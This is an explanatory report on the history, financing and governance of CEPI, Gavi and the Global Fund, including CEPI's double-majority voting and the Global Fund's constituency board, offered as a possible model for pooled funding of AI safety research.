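# CEPI, Gavi and the Global Fund as models for pooled funding of AI safety research

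## What the pooled health funds are and why they were set up

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are international organisations that collect money from governments, foundations and companies and spend it on infectious disease. Gavi began in 2000 and buys childhood vaccines for lower-income countries. The Global Fund followed in 2002 and pays for the prevention and treatment of the three diseases in its name. CEPI began in 2017 and pays researchers and companies to develop vaccines against diseases that cause epidemics. Each is a pooled fund, which means it combines its contributors' money and spends it under one set of rules.

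Funders of AI safety science (research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do) look at these bodies because they face a comparable problem. Governments, foundations and AI companies all have some reason to want the research, but none of them has much reason to pay for it on everyone else's behalf. The health funds have up to 25 years of experience pooling money from such different contributors under shared rules.

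### Vaccines that nobody orders

A company that develops a vaccine spends the money first and recovers it from sales. This works fairly well for measles vaccines, because health ministries buy doses for new children every year, but it doesn't work for Ebola vaccines. Nobody orders those once an outbreak ends, nobody can predict where the next one will start, and the governments that then need doses are often among the poorest in the world.

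Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar (2015), in *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund*, put the capital cost of one new vaccine, including the factory, at $500 million for the simplest and $1 billion or more for the most complex. They also cited an estimate that only about 7% of the projects that reach preclinical development (work in the laboratory and in animals) lead to a licensed vaccine. If every project had that chance, independently of the others, a funder would have to start ten for an even chance of at least one success. Only four large manufacturers still concentrated on developing vaccines, and they had little reason to take that risk for a product with small expected sales.

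Money for a new vaccine tends to run out between animal tests and early human trials, a gap that people in the field call the valley of death. A university laboratory can show that a candidate vaccine protects monkeys. The next steps are manufacturing it to the standard that regulators demand for human use, testing its safety in a small number of volunteers in a phase 1 trial, and getting the first evidence of a protective immune response. Most laboratories and small biotechnology firms cannot afford these steps, and a large company will not pay for them unless it expects a market for the vaccine. Ebola vaccines had been stuck at this stage for years. At least seven had been tested in monkeys by 2009, with encouraging results, but as Plotkin and colleagues recount, only one reached a phase 1 trial before the West African epidemic, and it went no further.

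An outbreak draws companies into vaccine development, but they may not stay. When Zika spread, large producers, universities and small firms set other work aside to develop vaccines. The review *Zika vaccines and therapeutics* describes how the commercial prospects then became doubtful, because cases fell quickly and nobody could predict the next outbreak.

The latest example is Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire species of Ebola virus that caused the West African epidemic. Kelland and Geddes (2026), in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, call the lack of a vaccine against it a clear-cut market failure and deny that poor scientific knowledge was to blame. Kelland is CEPI's chief scientific writer and the article appeared on Gavi's website, so the claim should be checked against the timetable of the response. Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental Bundibugyo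 vaccine 80 days after the first reported case in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. They credit earlier spending on the underlying vaccine technologies for part of that speed. Even so, researchers could hardly have overcome a deep scientific obstacle in the 80 days it took to overcome the lack of funding.

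The vaccine still came too late for many people. By 2 December, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths (*Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). Only days earlier, the first candidate vaccine made specifically against this virus had entered a trial of whether it prevents the disease, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), a notice from Epicentre, the research arm of Médecins Sans Frontières.

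### From the Ebola epidemic to CEPI

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 killed more than 11,000 people and had an economic and social cost of over $53 billion, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2019). In 2014 about 15 Ebola vaccines were in preclinical development and none was licensed. Field trials took a year to begin, and the epidemic was waning by the time anyone in West Africa received a dose.

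Officials and funders started to discuss a remedy while people were still dying. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, convened an expert meeting in Berlin in March 2015, chaired by Bill Gates. In July the vaccine scientists Stanley Plotkin and Adel Mahmoud published their proposal for a global vaccine-development fund in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Jeremy Farrar, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that pays for medical research. They wanted at least $2 billion to begin with, half from governments and half from foundations and industry. Scientists, their institutions and biotechnology companies would compete for grants, an independent panel would review the proposals, and grantees would have to meet milestones to keep their money. Donors would hold most of the votes on the board. The fund would support a candidate vaccine only through phase 2 trials and the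 production of a small stockpile. A pharmaceutical company, most likely with government help, would remain responsible for phase 3, the costly last stage that tests protection in large numbers of people.

To justify the money, they cited the estimated $8 billion that the Ebola emergency had already cost. They argued that a single vaccine candidate with human safety and immune data before 2014 might have let health workers vaccinate from the start of the epidemic and save thousands of lives. This is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated that the candidate would have worked or reached the right people in time. Lurie and Kelland, who have every reason to stress the value of vaccines, concede that case reporting and contact tracing in the 2026 outbreak are far too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

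Four expert reviews of the Ebola response called for a new system, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016 governments, companies, foundations and charities agreed to explore one. Norway provided the interim staff. John-Arne Røttingen of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health became interim chief executive in June, and an interim board first met in London on 31 August 2016. K. VijayRaghavan, the head of India's Department of Biotechnology, chaired it. Its members included Farrar and people from the Gates Foundation, Médecins Sans Frontières and the health ministries of Liberia and Ethiopia. GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and the Serum Institute of India, vaccine makers that might later apply for the fund's money, also had people on the board while the fund was being set up.

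CEPI launched publicly in Davos on 18 January 2017. CEPI (2017) named five founders: the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. The initial $460 million came from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. The Forum acted as convener, and India was still settling its amount. In November 2019, India was not on the list of contributors that Bernasconi and colleagues printed. Six large drug companies also backed the launch, and CEPI expected them to contribute expertise in developing and making vaccines.

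CEPI set out to raise $1 billion for its first five years, half the initial sum proposed in 2015. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* describes the aim as filling a "just-in-case" gap. CEPI would take candidates from preclinical work to the end of phase 2a, the early tests of safety and immune response, so that large trials could start as soon as an outbreak did. The first targets were the MERS coronavirus, Lassa virus and Nipah virus, with two promising candidates for each. Even this was ambitious for $1 billion, since an estimate cited in *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* puts the minimum cost of bringing vaccines for epidemic diseases through phase 2a at $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion. CEPI therefore had to limit its commitments, and in 2017 it promised only to look into possible support for vaccines against several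 strains of Ebola. When the Bundibugyo outbreak came nine years later, no vaccine against that virus was at an advanced stage.

### Gavi and the Global Fund

The two older funds answered a different failure. The products existed, and the people who needed them could not pay.

According to Shot@Life, a campaign of the United Nations Foundation, about 30 million children in poor countries were not fully immunised at the end of the 1990s, and high prices kept the newer vaccines from almost all of them. The Gates Foundation promised $750 million over five years, which Gavi describes as the seed money for its launch. Gavi brings together donor governments, recipient countries, WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, vaccine manufacturers and charities. By its own count, it has helped to immunise more than 1.2 billion children. It also pays for global stockpiles of vaccines against Ebola, cholera and other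 outbreak-prone diseases, which is where its work connects with CEPI's.

The Global Fund is a foundation under Swiss law. In its bylaws, the Global Fund (2016) calls itself a "financing institution" and says its purpose is to attract and invest additional money to end the epidemics of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Applicants send in proposals, an independent panel of experts reviews them, and the board approves the grants. The grants pay for such things as HIV drugs, tuberculosis tests and mosquito nets, but the Fund does not run clinics itself. The Global Fund's *2026 Results Report* (2026) gives its share of all international financing as 28% for HIV and 80% for tuberculosis. In Mali, the Fund has paid for all HIV drug treatment for over two decades.

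### Research funds and delivery funds

CEPI funds research whose outcome is uncertain, while Gavi and the Global Fund mostly buy and deliver products that already work. Almost every later comparison between them depends on this difference, which two payments from August 2026 illustrate.

In one of them, CEPI promised up to $16.5 million to Minapharm, an Egyptian drug company, for preclinical work and a phase 1 trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine. According to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026), this was the fifth candidate it had backed against the virus. CEPI backed five because most may fail. In the other, Gavi provided $7 million for a shipment of 70,000 doses of Ervebo, a vaccine already licensed against the Zaire species of Ebola. That comes to $100 a dose, and anybody can check whether the doses arrived, whereas in August nobody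 could say what CEPI's $16.5 million would produce.

A delivery fund can therefore promise its contributors that twice the money will pay for roughly twice the doses, at least until the people who are easy to reach have received them. A research fund can't make that promise because much of its spending will go to candidates that fail. A failure also doesn't prove that the candidate was a bad choice. Bernasconi and colleagues, who worked at CEPI, say it is difficult to know in advance which vaccine technology will succeed. So CEPI funds several candidates per disease and releases money in stages, with set milestones at which it can stop.

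Economists call the two ways of paying push and pull funding. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* defines push funding as up-front grants for promising projects and pull funding as rewards for output, such as prizes or market guarantees. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, CEPI provided push funding of more than $60 million for the first candidates, while Gavi provided pull funding of up to $40 million to help manufacturers build capacity before anybody knew whether a vaccine would reach the market. Gavi mostly funds delivery, but here its money was at risk too. In ordinary years, the funds keep to their separate roles. When Plotkin and colleagues compared the existing funds in 2015, they noted that neither Gavi nor the Global Fund paid for research, and this was a large part of their case for a new fund.

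Product-development partnerships are an older way to fund research. They are non-profit organisations that raise money from several sources and manage the development of drugs or vaccines for neglected diseases, with companies and universities as partners. The best-known example, the Medicines for Malaria Venture, dates from 1999. It was created in response to the malaria parasite becoming resistant to chloroquine, the cheapest and most widely used drug, and annual deaths rising to more than a million, as Health Policy Watch's *Can we win the malaria arms race* recounts. It received $2.3 billion between 2000 and 2023 and has brought 19 malaria medicines to market, according to Health Policy Watch's *Investment in Malaria Venture Yields 13x Health Benefits*.

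Internally, a partnership works much like CEPI. *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* describes how the board of the European Vaccine Initiative, a partnership with 18 active candidates, selects projects with advice from an independent scientific committee and drops any that miss the criteria for the next stage. Partnerships and CEPI differ more in their roles. The malaria venture stays with its medicines from the laboratory to the patient, whereas CEPI signs contracts with whoever has a promising candidate against a disease on its list. Sometimes CEPI funds a partnership, and one of its larger early awards, $54.9 million for a Lassa vaccine, went to the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative.

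### How large the funds are, and what the money is called

Donors have contributed or pledged $4.33 billion to CEPI since 2017, according to its April 2026 funding overview. About 13.5% of that ($585 million) came from foundations and private donors, and very little came from companies. In September, CEPI (2026) announced that Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom had since pledged another $240 million.

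Gavi's *Resource mobilisation update* (2026) sets a target of $10 billion for 2026–2030. According to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, 77% of Gavi's income comes from donor governments, foundations and private partners. The other 23% comes from what MOPAN calls innovative finance mechanisms, which suit the budget rules of particular donors.

The Global Fund is much larger than Gavi or CEPI. Governments had pledged $94.3 billion to it and paid $79.5 billion by 11 November 2026, according to the Global Fund's *Pledges and Contributions* (2026). Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that private-sector partners have invested $1.34 billion since 2002, less than 2% of what governments have paid.

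| Fund | Founded | Purpose | Size | Main kinds of contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI | 2017 | Develop vaccines against epidemic diseases | $4.33 billion contributed or pledged, 2017 to April 2026 | Governments; foundations and private givers about 13.5%; companies very little |
| Gavi | 2000 | Buy and deliver vaccines in lower-income countries | $10 billion target for 2026–2030 | Governments; the Gates Foundation; some private partners |
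| Global Fund | 2002 | Pay for prevention and treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | $94.3 billion pledged by governments since 2001, of which $79.5 billion paid | Governments; foundations and companies in small part |

The funds' sizes are not directly comparable because each fund reports its size differently. Roughly, CEPI has had a little under $500 million a year, Gavi is aiming for $2 billion, and the Global Fund raises and invests up to $5 billion (Global Fund, 2025).

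Headline totals can also include money that isn't new. When Gavi reported "over $9 billion" for its current period, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, pointed out that the sum included earlier commitments and money left over from the Covid-19 vaccine programme. Norway's 8 billion kroner, for instance, included 3 billion it had already promised.

A pledge is a publicly announced promise of money, which becomes a contribution when the contributor and the fund sign an agreement. By July 2026, half a year into the period the money was meant to fund, Gavi had signed agreements for more than $4.9 billion, just over 63% of the value of its pledges. At the Global Fund, most of the gap between pledges and payments is also recent and may still close, but some of it is old. Italy pledged €390 million for 2008–2010, and the fund's records still show only €130 million paid.

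Funds collect most of their pledges at a replenishment, a fundraising round held every few years to finance the next strategic period. CEPI holds one every five years, and the coming one covers 2027–2031, according to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026), a fact sheet from the American health-policy organisation KFF. Some contributions carry an earmark, a condition that limits them to certain uses. For example, the fact sheet reports that the United States pledged $50 million to CEPI's appeal for research on the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, so CEPI cannot use that money for Lassa fever.

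The secretariat is the permanent staff who run a fund under its board. At the Global Fund, the secretariat receives applications, negotiates and signs grant agreements, and oversees the monitoring of results, but the board decides which proposals get money. Contributors have their say above the secretariat. Every contributor to CEPI's pool may send one representative to CEPI's Investors Council, while donors to the Global Fund share eight of the twenty voting seats on its board.

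## CEPI: one vote per contributor, plus a majority of the money

Each contributor to CEPI has one vote in the Investors Council, however much it has given. CEPI's board makes nearly all the decisions, and people who represent no contributor hold eight of its twelve votes. Through the council, contributors can block the largest investments and choose the other four board members. In both kinds of vote, CEPI counts how much money the contributors on each side have given as well as how many of them there are.

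CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) create the governing bodies and divide powers among them. The *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) cover how contributors join the Council, vote and elect board members. If the two documents conflict, the Articles prevail.

### From pledge to vote

To join the Council and vote, a contributor must sign an agreement with CEPI that makes its first payment due within three months. CEPI must also approve the membership, and the contributor's representative must declare any interests and attend a briefing on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A government that has publicly pledged money but not yet signed may send an observer for up to six months. Observers cannot vote and do not receive board papers.

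Membership lasts as long as the binding commitment. A member that misses a payment becomes an observer, and if it still owes money after six months, it can no longer attend meetings. The penalty is mild but automatic, so nobody at CEPI has to make the awkward decision to punish a government.

CEPI sets no minimum contribution, so Ethiopia, which pledged money in September 2026, will count as much as Germany in a headcount once it has signed. In principle, a large contributor could gain extra votes by sending small sums through several friendly organisations, but CEPI can prevent this by refusing to admit those organisations. The board can delegate the decision to its Executive and Investment Committee, which accepts new investors under terms that CEPI (2026) approved in March.

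The money has to go into CEPI's general fund. In January 2018 the European Commission announced €250 million for relevant projects, but as an in-kind contribution through its own mechanisms (CEPI, 2018). Under today's rules, that kind of support would not earn a seat by itself.

Members get information as well as a vote. They receive the board's papers when board members do. Minutes published by CEPI (2023) show that in June 2023 members reviewed papers on manufacturing and regulation before the board met, and asked CEPI's managers to document their dealings with governments and international bodies more regularly. *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives* (Ravelo, 2022) reported that contributors can also ask to read CEPI's full contracts with vaccine developers, which the public cannot see. For a small contributor, this access may matter more than one vote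 among nearly thirty.

### Twelve votes on the board

Governments and international organisations that contribute to CEPI elect three board members, and contributing foundations elect one. The other eight board members are independent and chosen for their personal expertise. Five more people attend without a vote: CEPI's chief executive, the chairs of its two advisory groups, and representatives of WHO and of the World Bank, which holds CEPI's funds.

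In their 2015 plan, Plotkin and colleagues wanted donors to hold most of the board's votes, but at CEPI donors hold a third. An ordinary decision needs a majority of the members present, and the chair has a casting vote in a tie. If all twelve members attend, the eight independent members can pass a decision without the investors, with one vote to spare. The four investor members need the votes of three independent members, or two if one of the two is the chair.

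The investor members have more power over a few exceptional decisions. Borrowing money, going to court, replacing the auditors, merging with another organisation or removing a board member for misconduct requires nine votes, three quarters of all board members. There are only eight independent members, so the four investor members can block any of these decisions by voting together.

The board, not the contributors, elects the independent members from nominations by one of its committees. Under terms that CEPI (2026) published, the committee works with the Investors Council to get a good mix of skills and an orderly rotation, but the Council has no vote on the nominees.

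Independent members can also now stay longer. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2023), they normally served two years and could renew once for five, for a total of seven. Since April 2025, they can serve two years and renew twice for four years each, for a total of ten. The chair's limit rose from two three-year terms to two five-year terms, and the board can waive either limit. Jane Halton, a former head of Australia's finance department, has chaired the permanent board since 2018. Continuity is useful in a fund whose projects can take a decade. But short of leaving, contributors will find it hard to change a board that picks most of its own members and can keep them for ten years.

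The position of the four investor members is ambiguous. Under the Articles, the Council selects them to represent it. But the Council's selection criteria include a willingness to serve "without formally representing the Investors Council", and the Articles require every board member to exercise independent judgement in CEPI's interest. A German official on the board is therefore not supposed to vote on Germany's behalf. It is unclear whether a civil servant whose ministry pays into the fund can separate the two roles, especially as the criteria also include political support for CEPI and help with fundraising.

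### The double majority

When CEPI's chief executive wants to commit more than $100 million to a single investment, the Investors Council must approve the proposal before it goes to the board. Approval requires a double majority, which means that the supporters must make up more than half of the voters and account for more than half of the money contributors have committed. The board takes the final decision and can still reject a proposal that the Council has approved.

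Most of CEPI's awards are much too small to involve the Council. Even the roughly $60 million for the first Bundibugyo candidates would have been below the threshold if it had been a single proposal. The board decides on investments of that size on its own, and a board committee can approve investments of up to $50 million.

The wording would also let the board pass two $60 million proposals for the same vaccine without the Council's approval, because neither exceeds $100 million. Contributors would probably notice, since they see the board's papers, but their four board members could not block the proposals alone.

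To measure the money, CEPI counts contributions for the current strategic period in full and contributions for earlier periods at half their value:

weight = current contributions + ½ × earlier contributions

A government that gave $80 million in CEPI's first period and $60 million in the current one (2022–2026) has a weight of $100 million. The formula favors contributors who are still paying, but it also counts what the founders gave.

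CEPI's April 2026 funding overview lists 28 funders that paid into the current period. If these funders are the voters, the formula gives the following result.

| Contributor | Votes | Weighted money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | $512 million | 16.2% |
| Japan | 1 | $411 million | 13.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | $390 million | 12.3% |
| Norway | 1 | $376 million | 11.9% |
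| All others | 24 | $1,474 million | 46.6% |
| Total | 28 | $3,163 million | 100% |

A proposal then needs 15 votes, and its supporters must hold about $1,582 million of the weighted money. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and Norway together hold 53% of that money. If all four oppose a proposal, it fails because the other 24 contributors are about $108 million short. But the four cannot pass a proposal by themselves, because they are eleven votes short of the 15 they need.

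The veto disappears if any one of them changes sides. If Norway joined the 24 others, together they would hold 58% of the money and the proposal would pass. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom could then block it only with the help of other contributors worth about $269 million. Any fourteen small contributors can also veto a proposal, however little they have given, because that leaves the supporters one vote short of the fifteen they need.

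This is an illustration, because CEPI does not publish the current voting roll with the funding figures. Some of the 28 may no longer be members, and others may have joined. The four-country veto is fairly robust to such changes. If the total includes money from contributors that have since left, the four hold an even larger share of what remains. Their share would fall to half only if the others added about $215 million. According to CEPI, the European Union has since committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, which would not be enough on its own.

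The rules are also unclear about how many votes a proposal needs. The main text of the Council's terms requires a majority of all members, which would be 15 of 28 however many vote. The annex on voting procedure requires only a majority of the valid votes cast, provided that at least half the members vote. If 14 members voted, eight votes would pass a proposal as long as those eight members held more than half of the money. The four largest contributors would then need four allies instead of eleven. They could not pass a proposal alone under either version, but anyone who copies the double majority should specify which version they mean.

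Under the annex, CEPI leaves a contributor that abstains out of the vote count but still includes its money in the total when calculating the supporters' share. Abstaining is therefore close to neutral for a small contributor, but for a large one such as Germany it has nearly the same effect as voting no.

The weights will shift in January 2027, when CEPI's next strategic period begins and contributions for 2022–2026 start to count at half their value. Suppose two governments have each given $100 million for the current period and nothing before. Both drop to a weight of $50 million. If one of them signs a new agreement for $100 million, its weight rises to $150 million, three times the other's. A government that delays long enough may also lose its vote, because its membership ends with its old agreement. It then has six months as an observer, which the Council can extend. So contributors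 who want influence have a reason to sign early, when CEPI most needs new agreements.

The double majority protects large and small contributors from each other. If only money counted, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and Norway could approve any large investment between them, and the other 24 contributors would have little reason to attend. With one vote per contributor and no money test, the fifteen smallest could approve spending that consisted mostly of other contributors' money, and large contributors might well earmark their money or leave. But the double majority also lets either group block an investment, and it may do so when speed matters most, since a fund like CEPI is most likely to need more than $100 million for one project during a pandemic. The rules do allow for urgency in one respect, by letting the Council meet at less than the usual ten business days' notice in exceptional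 circumstances.

### Electing the investor members of the board

Contributors nominate themselves for board seats and may run on a joint ticket. Governments and international organisations vote among themselves for their three seats, and foundations do the same for theirs. A company that paid into the general fund would belong to neither group, so as the rules are worded, it could vote on large investments but not for any board member.

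If only one contributor stands and nobody objects, it gets the seat without a vote. Otherwise the members vote anonymously, and a candidate wins in the first round with more than half of the votes and more than half of the money, the same test as for a large investment. If no candidate passes, CEPI holds one runoff, because the seat has to be filled. It averages each candidate's percentage of the votes with the percentage of the money those voters account for, and the candidate with the highest average wins.

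Suppose 60% of the voters, who hold 30% of the money, support candidate A. The other 40%, who hold 70% of the money, support candidate B.

| Candidate | Share of votes | Share of money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 55% |

B wins, although most contributors preferred A. With two candidates, the winner is the one whose percentages of the votes and the money add up to more than 100. A percentage point of money counts as much as a percentage point of votes, so a candidate can make up for a lack of one with the other. When the Council votes on an investment, no amount of money can make up for missing votes. The runoff therefore favors large contributors more than an investment vote does, though a candidate with broad enough support can still beat their choice. If A had won 75% of the votes with the same 30% of the money, A would have won by 52.5 to 47.5.

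The largest contributors have not taken all the seats. On the list of members that CEPI published before its 2026 changes, officials or advisers from Germany, Japan and Indonesia held the three government seats. The British member's term had ended in May 2022, when Indonesia's member joined, and Norway had nobody on the board. Britain and Norway, two of the four governments that could together block a $100 million investment, therefore had no vote when the board decided on anything smaller. Indonesia's seat does not prove that the runoff is fair to small contributors, because a candidate who stands unopposed does not face a runoff.

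The two foundations that helped to found CEPI take turns holding the seat. Anita Zaidi of the Gates Foundation took over from Jeremy Farrar of Wellcome in January 2022. Wellcome's Alex Pym later held it for two years, and Katey Owen of the Gates Foundation succeeded him in 2026, according to Rogers in *Global health leaders join CEPI's Board and expert groups*. The rules permit this because foundations can replace the election procedure if they all agree.

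Investor members serve for three years and can stand for re-election once. They keep the seat only while their government or foundation keeps contributing. If its agreement expires and it does not sign a new one within three months, CEPI treats the member as having resigned.

### Changing the rules

CEPI does not weight votes by contribution when it changes its Articles. The Members Meeting decides on changes. It consists of the voting board members and the members of the Investors Council, each with one vote. A change needs the support of two thirds of all members, a majority of the independent board members and, separately, a majority of the Council.

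With 28 contributors and eight independent members there would be 36 votes, if CEPI counts the four contributors with board seats only once. Two thirds of 36 is 24. If all eight independent members favour a change, they need 16 contributors to join them; if only five do, they need 19. The 28 contributors have more than two thirds of the votes between them, but four of the independent members can still stop them by denying the change a majority in their own group. (If CEPI counted the four contributors twice, there would be 40 votes and a change would need 27.)

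Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and Norway have only four votes on changes to the constitution, so their veto over large investments doesn't extend to those changes. The Articles require the Council's approval for investments above $100 million, but the double majority and 50% weighting that create this veto are in the Council's terms of reference, and the board approves changes to those by an ordinary majority. On paper, eight independent members could approve a formula less favourable to the largest contributors, though this would be unwise because those contributors could stop paying. A government that joins a fund because of its voting weight would do well to check which document contains the formula.

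CEPI is even harder to close than to change. The members can vote to dissolve it by the same two-thirds rule, but at the same meeting they must unanimously adopt a plan for distributing its remaining assets to charitable organisations. Read literally, this allows the smallest contributor to hold up the dissolution.

### Who has sat on the board

The interim board of 2016 consisted of interested parties, including representatives of industry. Four of the 17 members listed in CEPI (2016) came from vaccine companies: GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, the Serum Institute of India and PaxVax, a smaller American firm. PaxVax's chief executive, Nima Farzan, represented the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association (PaxVax, 2016).

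The permanent board of January 2018 had no industry seats. One of its eight independent members, Rajeev Venkayya, ran the vaccine business of the Japanese drug company Takeda, but he sat as an individual. The others included Joanne Liu, international president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and David Reddy, who headed the Medicines for Malaria Venture. Three worked in or for poorer countries: Awa Coll-Seck, a minister in Senegal; Gagandeep Kang, a professor in Vellore, India; and John Nkengasong, director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention.

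Independent members can change jobs, however, and this changes the balance of the board. Reddy left the malaria venture while on the board and became head of IFPMA, the international trade body of the research-based drug industry. Venkayya moved from Takeda to run Aerium Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. By early 2026, two of the eleven voting members listed by CEPI held leading posts in the drug and biotechnology industry, up from one in 2018, although the composition rules had not changed. According to MedNous' *CEPI appoints board members* (2026), CEPI announced on 2 April 2026 that Luc Debruyne was joining the board. He replaced Reddy, who had served for eight years. Debruyne is a professor at the University of Leuven and a former president of GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine business. The board still has industry expertise and has to manage the conflicts of interest that come with it.

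Civil society (in global health, charities and campaign groups) lost its place on the board sooner, when Liu left in 2018. The board then removed much of the detail about prices and intellectual property from its policy on access to vaccines, and MSF had to protest from outside, in an open letter that Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* describes. Halton replied that the board had considered MSF's points in "great detail". MSF later complained that the board had no civil society representative. One more vote out of twelve might not have changed the outcome, but MSF's president would at least have taken part in the argument before the decision.

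A 2022 external review, commissioned by CEPI and led by health law specialist Sam Halabi, examined access to the Covid-19 vaccines CEPI had funded. It advised CEPI to consider adding a civil society representative, another member from a low- or middle-income country, or both to its Equitable Access Committee, which advises on how to carry out the access policy. The committee then had three members instead of the usual five. Halabi told Ravelo that the suggestion came from civil society groups and CEPI's own staff, and that governments and business were already well represented. He wanted more civil society voices at all levels of CEPI's work, but the review's recommendation concerned the committee, not the board.

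By the time Ravelo reported this, the board had changed. In May 2022, CEPI (2022) announced independent seats for Githinji Gitahi, the Kenya-based head of the health charity Amref Health Africa, and Samba Sow, a former health minister of Mali. Rizka Andalucia of Indonesia's health ministry took a government seat. Nkengasong left at the same time, which reduced the gain for poorer countries. In March 2023, another independent seat went for an initial two years to Soumya Swaminathan, an Indian scientist and former chief scientist at WHO, according to minutes from CEPI (2023).

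These appointments answered the critics' complaint about who was on the board, but they gave nobody a right to a seat. Gitahi spoke of bringing "the voice of communities" to CEPI, but no charity or community chose him, and under the Articles he serves in his individual capacity, as Liu did. When he leaves, the board may give his seat to anyone it likes. Poorer countries can get a Council vote by contributing and then stand for a government seat, as Indonesia did, but a campaign group with no money to give has no such route.

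## Gavi and the Global Fund: contributions decide who gets a seat

A government that gives enough to Gavi or the Global Fund gets a board seat, alone or shared with others, and each seat carries one vote. CEPI gives every contributor a vote and takes the size of contributions into account when they vote, through the double majority. The difference matters most to the largest donor. The United States provides 33% of the Global Fund's money, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*, but has one of the board's twenty votes.

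### Two groups of ten

The Global Fund's 20 voting seats are split equally between donors and implementers. The donor group consists of donor governments, foundations and companies. The implementer group consists of governments and organisations on the side that receives grants and carries out the programmes they fund. In December 2026 the seats were as follows, according to the Global Fund's *Members* and, for the countries in the Point Seven group, the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board*.

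| Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|
| United States | Eastern and Southern Africa |
| United Kingdom | West and Central Africa |
| Germany | Eastern Mediterranean |
| France | Eastern Europe and Central Asia |
| Japan and South Korea | Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | South East Asia |
| European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain | Western Pacific |
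| Point Seven: Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden | NGOs from developing countries |
| Private foundations | NGOs from developed countries |
| Private sector | Communities living with the three diseases |

Most of these seats belong to constituencies, each a group of contributors or recipients that shares one seat. Each constituency sends a board member and an alternate. Under the bylaws, as last amended (Global Fund, 2022), board members represent their constituencies. A German official therefore votes on Germany's behalf on this board, but is not supposed to do so on CEPI's.

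The board tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, any voting member can call a vote, and the motion then needs two thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of a group are present, the motion needs seven of their votes, so any four can block it. A proposal can therefore fail with sixteen of the twenty members in favour, if the other four are all in the same group. Absences make blocking easier, because the board can meet with only six members of a group present, and any three of those six can then block a motion.

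The board can also act without a formal vote. A motion passes on a "no-objection" basis unless four members of one group object, so four donor members or four implementers can stop a grant by themselves. A motion to refuse a funding commitment is harder to block, because it fails only if four members of each group object.

The chair and vice-chair have no vote, and the two posts alternate between the groups every three years. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair in October 2026. Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who had served in the constituencies for communities and for Latin America, became vice-chair at the same time.

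*Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (Rivers 2014) makes the best-argued criticism of the two-group rule. Bernard Rivers had founded Aidspan, a Nairobi organisation that monitors the Global Fund, and had watched the Fund's board meetings for a decade. He wrote that the founders needed the rule at first to convince everyone that rich governments could not push through whatever they wanted. By 2014 he thought that everyone accepted this and that the rule mostly caused trouble, because delegations had sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way. He compared the Fund with six similar organisations, including Gavi, and found that none had such a restrictive voting rule. He proposed requiring only a two-thirds majority of all 20 members.

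His version would still require at least 14 votes, but they could be split differently between donors and implementers. All ten implementers and four donor members could pass a motion against the other six donor members, even if those six represented nearly all the money. Donors could outvote implementers in the same way. Rivers may have been right that neither side would abuse this, but a government deciding whether to put a billion dollars into a fund might not want to take that risk. The two-group rule was still in the bylaws when the board amended them in 2022.

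Rivers also described the drawbacks of giving so many parties a seat. Each member could bring a delegation of up to ten, and as many as 150 people could be in the boardroom. Members who asked to speak often waited half an hour or more, by which time the discussion had moved on. The board had no members who were independent of a constituency, and he suggested adding two. He had interviewed more than two dozen officials and delegates, split fairly evenly among donors, implementers, managers and other experts, so these complaints probably came from more than one group.

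### The formula for the eight government seats

Each group decides how to fill its own seats. In 2008 the board asked the donor governments for a transparent method based "principally on levels of contributions". It expected this to bring in larger and more punctual payments, according to the Global Fund's *Guidance for Board Seat Allocation for Public Donors* (2008). The donors have used such a framework since about 2010. They agreed the version described here in March 2018, and it appears in the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018). They planned to review it every three years, so some details may have changed, but South Korea's arrival on the board in 2026 is consistent with the 2018 terms.

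The donors redo the allocation every three years, around 15 March of the first year of a replenishment period. They start by weighting what each government has given over nine years:

weighted giving = 50% × current period + 30% × previous three years + 20% × the three years before that

For the two earlier periods, only money paid counts. For the current period, money already paid counts in full and unpaid pledges count at 80%. If a government has made no pledge, the secretariat estimates what it will give. A constituency's donor share is its members' weighted contributions divided by those of all eligible governments. The calculation excludes foundations and companies.

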